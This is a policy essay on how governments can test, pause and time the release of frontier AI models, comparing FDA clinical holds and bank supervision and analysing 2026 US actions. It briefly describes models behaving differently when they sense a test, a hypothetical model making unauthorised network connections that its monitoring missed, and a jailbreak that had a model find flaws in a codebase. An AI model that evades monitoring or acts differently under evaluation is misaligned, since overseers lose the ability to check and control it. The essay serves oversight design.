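Government testers can examine a model without relying entirely on the lab's description of it. In 2025, for example, CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the agent in some circumstances. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to internal information and versions of OpenAI's systems that ordinary customers did not have.

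Pre-release access usually comes late in development, after the lab has trained the model and perhaps used it internally. The lab might provide an earlier version than the one it sells, or withhold a stronger internal model. Testers who see only the model's answers may miss problems that show up in its intermediate reasoning or activity logs. Even testers with full access can get misleading results, because some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that the scenario seemed artificial.

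The British institute has been able to hire on a scale that the early budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, did not allow. In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for what became CAISI. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is rough, since CAISI can draw on other parts of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses it.

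CAISI has also had less continuity. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed it and put more emphasis on standards and national security, and reports in 2026 described another renaming, to CAISSI. Britain's institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025 but kept most of its research programme. Frequent changes can make a testing body's work harder, because labs share sensitive information more readily with people they have worked with before.

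The workload could grow quickly. If five labs each submitted three models a year and each model needed 30 days of testing, CAISI would have 450 days of testing to do each year. It would sometimes have to test more than one model at once, with separate teams, computers and security arrangements. If it lacked any of these, officials would have to delay a release or let it proceed after a hurried test.

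### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. The evaluator could see a risky plan before a training run starts, read an agent's logs the next morning and ask the engineer who wrote the monitoring software why it missed something. This is the only method by which outsiders could routinely learn of a problem about as soon as the lab's own staff do.

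Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to accepting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's November agreements with four private evaluators give much deeper access than testers get from only sending questions to a finished model. But an evaluator with access to material doesn't necessarily have a desk, a place in planning meetings or permission to speak to any employee.

In a stricter model, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns resident inspectors to commercial nuclear power plants. Plant operators must give them office space and prompt access to the site, and may not warn staff that an inspector is present unless the inspector asks them to. The commission also limits how long inspectors stay at one plant, partly to keep them from becoming too close to its managers. An AI lab could offer similar terms voluntarily, but unless a contract or statute prevented it, the lab could withdraw them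 after an unwelcome finding.

An evaluator with continuous access to a lab may come to depend on the lab's staff for explanations, computing power and future work. Confidentiality terms can also stop the evaluator from telling the government about a danger. If a lab lets an evaluator attend every safety meeting but report only to the lab's chief executive, the oversight body learns nothing from the evaluator. The access agreement would need to specify which findings the evaluator may send to officials, how soon, and whether the lab can edit them first.

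A regulator with a direct channel into a company may still fail to act on what it learns. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had examiners inside Wells Fargo while employees there were opening accounts without customers' permission. The misconduct became a national scandal in 2016. The office's review the next year found that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives but had not followed them up adequately.

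## Writing an order: reasons, scope, time limit and conditions for lifting it

An examiner's finding doesn't change anything at a lab until an official turns it into an instruction. If the instruction is an order, the project lead has to work out from its wording what to stop, and an outsider, such as a judge or legislator, has to decide whether the officials had good grounds. If an oversight body's entire order to Alder were "Alder must pause its dangerous training until it is safe," the project lead could hardly tell which training to stop, and the outsider could hardly tell why the officials had ordered the pause.

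### What the one-line order lacks

Alder's lawyers would look for the letter's legal basis, meaning the statute, the section and the finding that the section requires. If the letter doesn't state it, they can't tell whether ignoring the letter would break the law, and a court can't check whether the power covers training.

The letter also doesn't make clear which decision it affects. "Training" could mean the large run now under way, small experiments or minor adjustments for a customer. A cautious project lead would stop all of it, including work the officials may never have meant to stop, while a less cautious one would stop only the most obvious run.

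The order needs to identify the model and the training run exactly. During training, a lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can restart from any of them under a new name. Officials can cover such restarts by citing the run's number and the checkpoint's hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Vague terms also cause trouble in existing rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted "remote access" to advanced AI chips in November 2026 without defining the term.

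If the order gives no evidence, Alder's engineers don't know which fault to repair and a judge has little to review. The EU's AI Act guards against this by requiring the Commission to evaluate a model before ordering measures against a systemic risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that a US court permanently blocked one of the government's designations of Anthropic, partly on procedural grounds. Officials can put classified evidence in a secret annex, but they still have to tell the project lead enough to act on.

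If an order has no start time, Alder could claim that it needs two weeks to wind down the run, while officials could accuse it of disobedience after an hour. A pause with no end date can outlast the concern behind it because nobody has to reconsider it, and outsiders may not know whether it still applies. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a newspaper report that the US government had dropped its request that labs not share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

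Some exceptions make an order safer. Alder's staff may need to run the model on isolated computers to find out what went wrong, and a total ban would prevent that. Other exceptions avoid waste. The November chip rule, for example, allows shipments already on their way to proceed if the companies complete them within 30 days.

Officials also need proof of compliance, such as records from the software that assigns computers to each job. Without it, they must rely on Alder's word that the run has stopped, and a company that obeyed has no agreed way to prove it.

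The words "until it is safe" let the officials alone decide the conditions for lifting the order. Alder can't plan its repairs, and officials under political pressure could end the pause without any improvement. The Commerce Department ended its export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards (The American Bazaar, *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026), but outsiders had no published standard for judging the result.

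Finally, the letter gives no route of appeal. It should specify who will hear an objection, how long they have to decide and whether the pause continues in the meantime. Without a route of appeal, a lab has to sue or lobby the White House, and lobbying favours labs with better connections.

### How a clinical hold works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long issued orders that contain most of these elements. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the agency, which has 30 days to review the plan before the trial can begin. The agency can issue a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has started.

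The grounds appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). The FDA can stop a phase 1 trial, the earliest kind in people, for any of these reasons:

- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators named in the application aren't qualified to run it.
- The brochure that informs them about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
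- The application lacks the information needed to assess the risks.
- A trial for a life-threatening disease excludes patients merely because the drug might affect their fertility or future children.

The same grounds apply to later trials, which the FDA can also stop if their design is clearly unable to meet their stated aims.

Missing information is probably the most useful of these grounds for AI. A drug company has to give the FDA enough evidence to judge its drug, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. An AI regulator with a similar power could suspend a run because Alder had skipped a containment test, without having to show that the model would escape.

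The regulation sets out the procedure:

1. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. Guidance from the FDA notes that discussion can resolve most potential holds.
2. A division director, or someone acting for the director, imposes the hold, by telephone if necessary. The order identifies the studies it covers and briefly explains the reasons.
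3. The director sends a written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days at most.
4. The company sends a complete response to the problems that the FDA has identified.
5. Within 30 days of receiving that response, the FDA lifts or maintains the hold in writing and gives its reasons.

The trial can't resume until the FDA gives permission, even if the agency misses its deadline. A company that disagrees can ask for reconsideration through the agency's ombudsman and dispute procedures, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. If all the studies under an application stay on hold for a year, the agency may make the application inactive.

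In 1997 Congress wrote into law the FDA's 30-day deadline for replying to a company's response (Federal Register, 1998). The 30 days start only when the response is complete, so an agency could gain time by asking for more information. In 2018 the FDA set a timeframe for telling companies that a response was incomplete, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). The process can still be slow. If the FDA imposes a hold on 1 March, explains it on 31 March and receives a complete response 60 days later, it can reply on 29 June without missing a deadline, and by then Alder might have a newer model.

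A hold can also be partial. MacroGenics, a drug company, paused enrolment in a cancer trial after serious safety events in four patients, including one treatment-related death. The FDA then barred new patients from the trial but let existing ones continue treatment, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* and CURE (2026). An AI regulator could similarly stop a lab from admitting new users without cutting off a hospital that already relied on its model.

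In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. The most common reasons for a hold concerned the drug's chemistry or manufacture. These figures are old and leave out holds on trials that had already begun, but they suggest that a hold more often delays a project than ends it.

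Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* noted that information about holds comes from the companies, so outsiders can judge few of these decisions. Relying on companies for this information would work badly for AI. A drug trial mainly endangers volunteers, whom its investigators can warn, but an escaped AI agent may harm people who have never heard of the lab.

### How bank examiners move from findings to orders

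Bank examiners usually begin in private. They send a bank a "matter requiring attention", a written finding of a problem the bank is expected to correct, or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is more urgent. If that isn't enough, they can lower the bank's confidential rating and draw up a memorandum of understanding, a non-public agreement on how the bank will fix the problems.

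Formal orders, which are normally public, come next. Under the statute quoted in the Federal Register (2026), an agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice. It can issue a temporary order before the proceedings end if waiting would probably cause insolvency or serious losses. Some reckless practices carry penalties of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

Silicon Valley Bank failed before its examiners moved beyond private steps. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and in November 2021 examiners issued six findings about its liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. They considered rating its governance deficient that autumn but decided they lacked support for a downgrade so soon after an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory.

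Supervisors lowered Silicon Valley Bank's rating in August 2022, in a letter later published by the Federal Reserve (2023), and told the bank that a memorandum of understanding would follow "shortly". On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. California closed the bank the next day, 205 days after the letter, when the memorandum was still a draft.

*Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, blamed the bank's directors and managers first but also called the supervision "too deliberative" and too focused on accumulating evidence. According to the review's chapter on supervision, staff described pressure to reduce burdens on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021, staff warned the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

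*Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving to an enforcement action. GAO's recommendation to add such criteria was still open in August 2026. A second GAO report, from November 2024, suggested that the lack of enforceable guidelines on governance and risk management may also have delayed tougher action. A weak legal basis can therefore slow officials down before any court reviews their order.

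Signing the memorandum sooner might not have saved the bank. The draft, published as the Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), gave the bank 90 days to submit plans on subjects such as board oversight, internal audit and liquidity tests. If both sides had signed on the day of the August letter, the bank could have waited until 15 November to submit them. Each plan had to be "acceptable to the Supervisors", but the draft set no measurable standard for acceptance. It also didn't require the bank to rely less on uninsured deposits or reduce its exposure to rising interest rates, two of its main weaknesses.

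Two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, drew a different lesson from the failure. Their rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026, lets examiners issue a matter requiring attention only over an actual breach of law or an imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that an enforcement action over a continuing unsafe practice requires harm to be likely. Examiners must also tell the bank the basis for their finding. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

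The two agencies cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) had also argued for focusing on risks that might make a bank fail. Opponents of the rule replied that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of trouble.

Requiring an AI regulator to prove that harm is likely would work badly, because the regulator would seldom have that much proof before an accident. But the agencies are right to worry about paperwork. If an order only requires Alder to write a better containment policy, the dangerous run could continue while managers write it.

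### What officials can measure at a lab

Measures of dangerous AI capability are less settled than the evidence and measures used to regulate drugs and banks. Drug regulators can ask for animal studies, a stated dose and a trial with a control group, all of which companies already know how to provide. Bank supervisors use capital ratios, which compare a bank's own funds with its assets, and the law requires increasingly severe action as capital falls.

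Suppose Alder's model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a simulated break-in, and the regulator's limit is 20%. The model passes if testers count single attempts, but fails if they count the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, which is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Better tools or more time could raise the figure. If an order refers only to "dangerous cyber capability", Alder and the regulator can each choose the number that suits them.

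Even a well-established measure can miss a danger. Examiners considered Silicon Valley Bank's capital satisfactory in 2022, and GAO has warned since the 1990s that capital can lag behind other signs of trouble. For AI labs, officials can sometimes test safeguards directly, for example by checking whether a network blocks outside connections or how quickly an alarm reaches staff, without agreeing on how skilled the model is at hacking. An order should rely on such tests where it can. If it needs a capability score, officials should set the tools, time and number of attempts for the test in advance.

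### A model order for Alder

The order below suspends one training run. The Frontier Model Safety Act and the Office of Model Safety are fictional, because no American statute clearly gives an agency this power. An episode is one attempt by the model at a training task, and (J) marks a choice that depends on judgement.

Order 7 from the Office of Model Safety to Alder, 5 April 2027

1. Legal basis. Section 12 of the Frontier Model Safety Act lets the Office suspend a training run for 30 days, renewable once, if it finds a substantial risk of serious harm outside the lab. The penalty for disobedience is up to $1 million a day.
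2. Decision affected. Alder must suspend reinforcement learning as described in paragraph 3. This order does not restrict releases or other research.
3. Model and run. The order covers run RL-31 of the model Alder-4, and any other reinforcement learning run that starts from the checkpoint identified by hash in Annex A or from a later checkpoint (J).
4. Evidence. On 1 and 2 April, the model made unauthorised outside connections in 12 of the 600 episodes that examiners sampled. Alder's monitoring missed all 12. Annex B contains the logs. The Office has found no damage but considers the risk substantial (J).
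5. Dates. Alder must stop the run by 18:00 on 5 April. The order ends at 18:00 on 5 May unless the Office renews it in writing with updated reasons (J).
6. Exceptions. Alder may save the run's current state and test the model on a sealed network with simulated outside systems.
7. Proof of compliance. By 18:00 on 6 April, the project lead must send a signed statement and the job records for every computer used in the run. An Office examiner may inspect later records until the order ends.
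8. Conditions for lifting. The Office will lift the order when an independent tester confirms that:
   - the model attempts no unauthorised connection in 300 new episodes (J);
   - the network blocks all 50 connection methods in Annex C;
   - the monitoring alerts staff within five minutes in at least 95 of 100 staged violations (J).
9. Reply and appeal. The Office must report any gap in Alder's evidence within two working days and decide within five working days of receiving complete evidence. Alder may appeal by 15 April to a panel that took no part in the order. The panel must rule within seven days, and the run stays suspended meanwhile (J). Alder may also go to court.

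Requiring 300 clean episodes could miss a partial fix. Examiners found unauthorised connections in 2% of episodes, so if Alder fixed nothing, its chance of passing would be 0.98<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.2%. If Alder reduced the rate to 0.1%, it would have a 74% chance of passing. At that rate, 100,000 episodes would still produce about 100 unauthorised attempts. Requiring 3,000 clean episodes would cut the chance of passing to about 5%, but testing would cost ten times as much. These sums assume that the test episodes resemble the real ones. The network test provides a second defence, so 300 may be enough, but the officials should explain why they chose it.

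Because paragraph 3 includes later checkpoints, Alder can't restart the same work under a new name, but the order may also halt harmless work for customers. Alder could ask for a narrower exception if it can show that a particular run doesn't give the model tools or network access.

Under paragraph 5, the suspension lapses if officials do nothing, whereas an FDA hold continues until the agency lifts it. Automatic expiry protects Alder from a forgotten order and suits a run that staff can stop again. It would be a poor choice for an order against publishing a model's weights, because if the order lapsed by mistake and the weights were published, nobody could recall the copies.

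The finding in paragraph 4 is the hardest to judge. The 12 connections did no known damage, and Alder could fairly argue that they show a faulty network rather than a dangerous model. A pause still seems justified, because the monitoring missed all 12 and Alder would lose at most a month on one run unless the Office renewed the order.

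## Directing when a model is released

Delaying a release affects customers, competitors and anyone whose computers the model could help to attack, whereas the fictional order to Alder would stop work that nobody outside the lab was using. In June 2026 the US government tried three ways of controlling releases. On 2 June President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for government testing before release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched two models, the Commerce Department ordered it to withhold them from foreigners. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners.

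### Voluntary access before release

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design the scheme. It works in stages:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for advanced hacking abilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
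2. A lab asks the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director.
3. If the model qualifies, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The lab and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last. If Alder gives the government access on 1 March, its partners can start on 31 March. If their stage lasts another 30 days, the public waits until 30 April.

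That stage is meant to give defenders, such as banks and hospitals, early access to a skilled hacking model so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers have the same tool. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to check reported weaknesses and coordinate the repairs. Early access works less well for biological risks, because a hospital can update its software in a month but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in some other way might never qualify.

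People disagreed about how long the government's access should last. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed text with a May draft that allowed up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Trump pulled the draft at the last minute. Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross revived it over David Sacks's opposition, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* noted that an even earlier draft would reportedly have made the reviews mandatory.

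The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Before the May draft, some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", and Tech Policy Press read the clause, in both the draft and the signed order, as ruling that out. The clause gives labs limited protection, because it restricts only what agencies can do under that section, and another section preserves any powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The order also gives labs no rights they can enforce in court, so a lab can't sue under it if the review overruns or an official leaks its secrets.

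A lab faces no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for someone else's model. Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise concluded that the voluntary order had mandatory implications. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the administration could use the government's role in choosing partners against companies it is in conflict with.

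Dean Ball called the order a mistake that lays the groundwork for licensing, and objected to classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system. The AI policy specialist Dave Kasten thought 30 days of testing was a reasonable compromise. Both views are plausible. Thirty days is a modest demand for a model that could hack into hospitals, but the government could turn a testing system with a threshold, a timetable and a responsible agency into a licensing system just by adding a penalty.

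### The unpublished August framework

The agencies finished the detailed framework at the start of August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Most of what outsiders know about the text comes from people who described it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these details:

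- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the lab keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- During the 30 days, the lab limits its own employees' access, stores the model in a high-security environment and keeps detailed logs of who uses it.
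- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged the companies to submit models close to their final form. An earlier version might behave differently from the one customers will get, but testing a nearly final model leaves the lab less time to correct a fault. If NSA testers find on day 25 that Alder's model will help with an attack it should refuse, Alder can add a filter or postpone the launch, but it probably can't retrain the model by day 30.

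Excluding open models is the weakest part of the scheme. A lab can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model. The administration may have reasoned that open models usually trail the best closed ones, and that Chinese developers, who publish many of them, would not volunteer for an NSA review. Neither reason applies to an American lab that plans to publish the weights of a model near the frontier.

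There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its tests, a lab could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the agency. That argument doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, such as how a lab applies or who settles a disagreement, and the executive order did not classify those parts. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

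Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme harder to join. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not take part because they knew too little about the scheme. Fortune (2026) noted that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or which partners would get early access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The White House had still not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September.

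Some labs were already giving the government early access. Google announced on 21 July that it had let officials use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The framework could make such arrangements more predictable, but only for companies that know its contents.

### The request over GPT-5.6

Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed and postponed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already complaining about the arrangement in the week of 22 June, and GPT-5.6 launched publicly on 9 July, so the restriction lasted at least 11 days.

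OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but Commerce had just shown, with its order on Anthropic, what could happen to a lab that launched over officials' objections. That recent order gave the request more force than the one over Mythos in the spring, even though the law hadn't changed.

Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", CNA reported. OpenAI also said it didn't believe this kind of arrangement should become the long-term default.

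Altman's distinction between testing a model and choosing its customers is useful. To test a model, officials need access to it and perhaps a delay, but choosing its customers gives them power over companies that have nothing to do with the risk. Suppose two American firms sell software that finds security flaws, and officials approve only one of them to use GPT-5.6. That firm can offer a better product for weeks, and the other has no obvious way to appeal. Officials could also use this power to reward political allies, or customers could suspect them of doing so even when the choice was honest.

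Officials know some things that OpenAI doesn't. They may know which water companies are under attack, or that a respectable-looking customer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. They could use that knowledge without approving each customer. The government could publish conditions for early access, such as operating critical infrastructure and passing a security check, and let the lab choose among the companies that meet them. It could keep a veto for specific security reasons and record its reasons each time, so that an inspector or a congressional committee could examine them later.

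### The order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public. Anthropic had offered earlier versions of Mythos only to selected partners because the models were capable of hacking.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter arrives at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
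| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Anthropic announces that it may offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic plans to start restoring access |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei. According to Business Standard, it required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply, but not why the restrictions were necessary.

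Anthropic had to cut off Americans, although the letter didn't order it to, because the rule depended on users' citizenship or immigration status, and online services mostly have information about users' locations. An internet address can suggest that someone is in Chicago, but it can't show whether that person is an American citizen, a permanent resident or a French student. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have left many foreign users with access, and checking everyone's passport or residence papers would have taken far longer than an evening.

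Business customers also made the order harder to comply with. An American bank might have thousands of employees using Fable through one account, some of them foreign citizens on work visas. Anthropic would have needed the bank to identify those employees and block their access. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access, including any who worked on the safeguards that worried the government.

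### Two explanations for the order

Anthropic thought a jailbreak had prompted the directive. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The government attributed the discovery to a trusted partner, which Gold identified as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The jailbreak reportedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

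Anthropic described the jailbreak as much less serious. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known weaknesses. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that defenders used this ability every day.

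The disagreement is partly about how broad the jailbreak was. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, while a narrow one works only for certain tasks. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable, although it expected someone to find one eventually. It tried to make narrow jailbreaks of little use and universal ones hard to find, and to watch for both. To help with this, it required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable, a policy that it said harmed its relations with customers.

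The other explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to give the government unrestricted use of its models. The evidence for this is circumstantial: Anthropic had an earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military use, and Lutnick did not describe the actual danger in his letter.

The jailbreak explanation has better support. Anthropic itself gave it and called the order a misunderstanding rather than accusing the government of retaliation. Anthropic had reasons to be tactful, since it wanted its models back and had recently filed for a stock market listing. But later events also suggest a security problem, since engineers met officials within three days and the controls ended after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Both explanations could be partly true, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic might have reacted more harshly to a modest jailbreak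 than they would have with another lab.

### How well Commerce wrote the order

An urgent order can sometimes come before a full written explanation, but even when the FDA imposes a hold by telephone, it gives brief reasons. Lutnick's letter included none, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The company's engineers had to guess which weakness to repair, and customers could not judge whether their use of Fable had been dangerous.

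The letter identified the two models clearly, but it restricted the wrong people if the jailbreak was the problem. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, the order in practice kept the jailbreak from everyone. An order to suspend the affected function, or to stop admitting new users, would have been fairer, but it might have been hard to write. If the jailbreak really amounted to asking for help with faulty code, blocking it would have blocked much of what programmers buy these models for.

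The order applied "until further notice," with no end date and no deadline for officials to reconsider it. It lasted 18 days, which is short by the standards of most regulators. Anthropic's standing probably helped, because it could get meetings with Commerce over a single weekend. A smaller lab that received the same letter might have waited longer.

Anthropic knew how to apply for a licence but didn't know what it had to prove to get one. The licence system let Commerce lift the restriction in stages, and it first allowed organisations it trusted to use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model. That sequence makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the models. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any plan to require approval for new models.

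The order also showed that voluntary testing does not rule out a later restriction. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before the launch, and said they had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Another part of the US government still restricted the model three days after its release. The 30 days would be more useful to a lab if officials had to give it a written list of unresolved objections at the end. Commerce could still act on new evidence, such as a jailbreak found later, but it would have to explain what had changed.

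| | Voluntary access | GPT-5.6 request | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before trusted partners get the model | Before the public launch | Three days after launch |
| Who decides whether to wait | The lab | The lab, under pressure | Commerce |
| Who chooses early users | The lab and the government | The government approves them | Commerce, through licences |
| Length | Up to 30 days, plus the partners' stage | At least 11 days | 18 days |
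| Legal penalty for refusing | None | None | Criminal and civil penalties |

Testing before release is usually the least disruptive of the three, because customers haven't yet built anything on the model. But it can't replace the power to act afterwards, because millions of users will try things that no testers thought of, and some of the most serious jailbreaks will appear only then.

### What a delay costs

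A frontier model may be the best available for only a short time before a rival overtakes it. Suppose Alder's new model would be the most capable on the market for seven weeks, or 49 days, if Alder released it today. Dividing each delay by 49 gives its share of that period:

| Delay | Example | Share of a 49-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | The Fable 5 order | 18 ÷ 49, or about 37% |
| 30 days | The longest government access under the June order | 30 ÷ 49, or about 61% |
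| 60 days | 30 days for the government and 30 for partners | 60 ÷ 49, or about 122% |
| 90 days | The longest government access in the May draft | 90 ÷ 49, or about 184% |

After a 30-day delay, Alder's model would lead for only 19 days. After a 90-day delay, a competitor would overtake it 41 days before it went on sale. If the lead were longer, each delay would use up a smaller share of it. But a lead anywhere near this short would help explain why some in the industry wanted the 90 days cut to 14.

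The calculation assumes that the delay affects only Alder. If every lab waits 30 days, each model comes out a month later but leads for as long as before. Delaying one lab, as the Fable order did, therefore harms its competitive position more than an equal delay for every lab would. A secret threshold makes this worse, because a lab can't tell whether its rivals face the same wait.

A lab's revenue also depends on more than having the most capable model. Many customers choose a model because it is cheap or because their software already works with it, and they don't leave as soon as a rival scores higher. If the government's testing overlaps with tests the lab would have run anyway, 30 days of access might delay the release by only a week or two. Withdrawing a model after launch can cost more per day than postponing it, because customers who rely on the model have to stop work or find a replacement.

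Above all, the percentages leave out what the public gains when testers find a fault in time. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost Alder and its customers $300 million, and an undetected fault could lead to an attack causing $10 billion in damage. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 3 percentage points, since 3% of $10 billion is $300 million. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely. But Alder would bear much of the cost of the delay and perhaps little of the damage, so it has reason to release the model sooner than the public would want.

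Some faults are also quick to repair, such as the ChatGPT Agent flaws that OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. A set waiting period wastes time in such cases, so a better rule would let the lab release the model as soon as the testers finish.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute made the process transparent, fair and clear. Congress had not passed such a statute by the start of December 2026. The main proposals differ on who should test models and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

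In its June policy blueprint, OpenAI proposes mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable frontier models, but says that CAISI should not be able to "approve or block deployments", Transformer reported. The lab would still decide whether to release the model. Under this arrangement, labs may speak more openly to engineers who can't punish them, and testers can report an uncertain result without worrying that it will automatically cost a company billions. But a lab could release a model the day after CAISI found it dangerous. OpenAI also has a clear interest in keeping the final decision. Its proposal would work much better if an official outside CAISI could act on the findings.

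In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year and had it license private auditors to judge whether a lab's safeguards were good enough and whether the lab was following its own rules. The draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which lost it the support of many AI safety groups.

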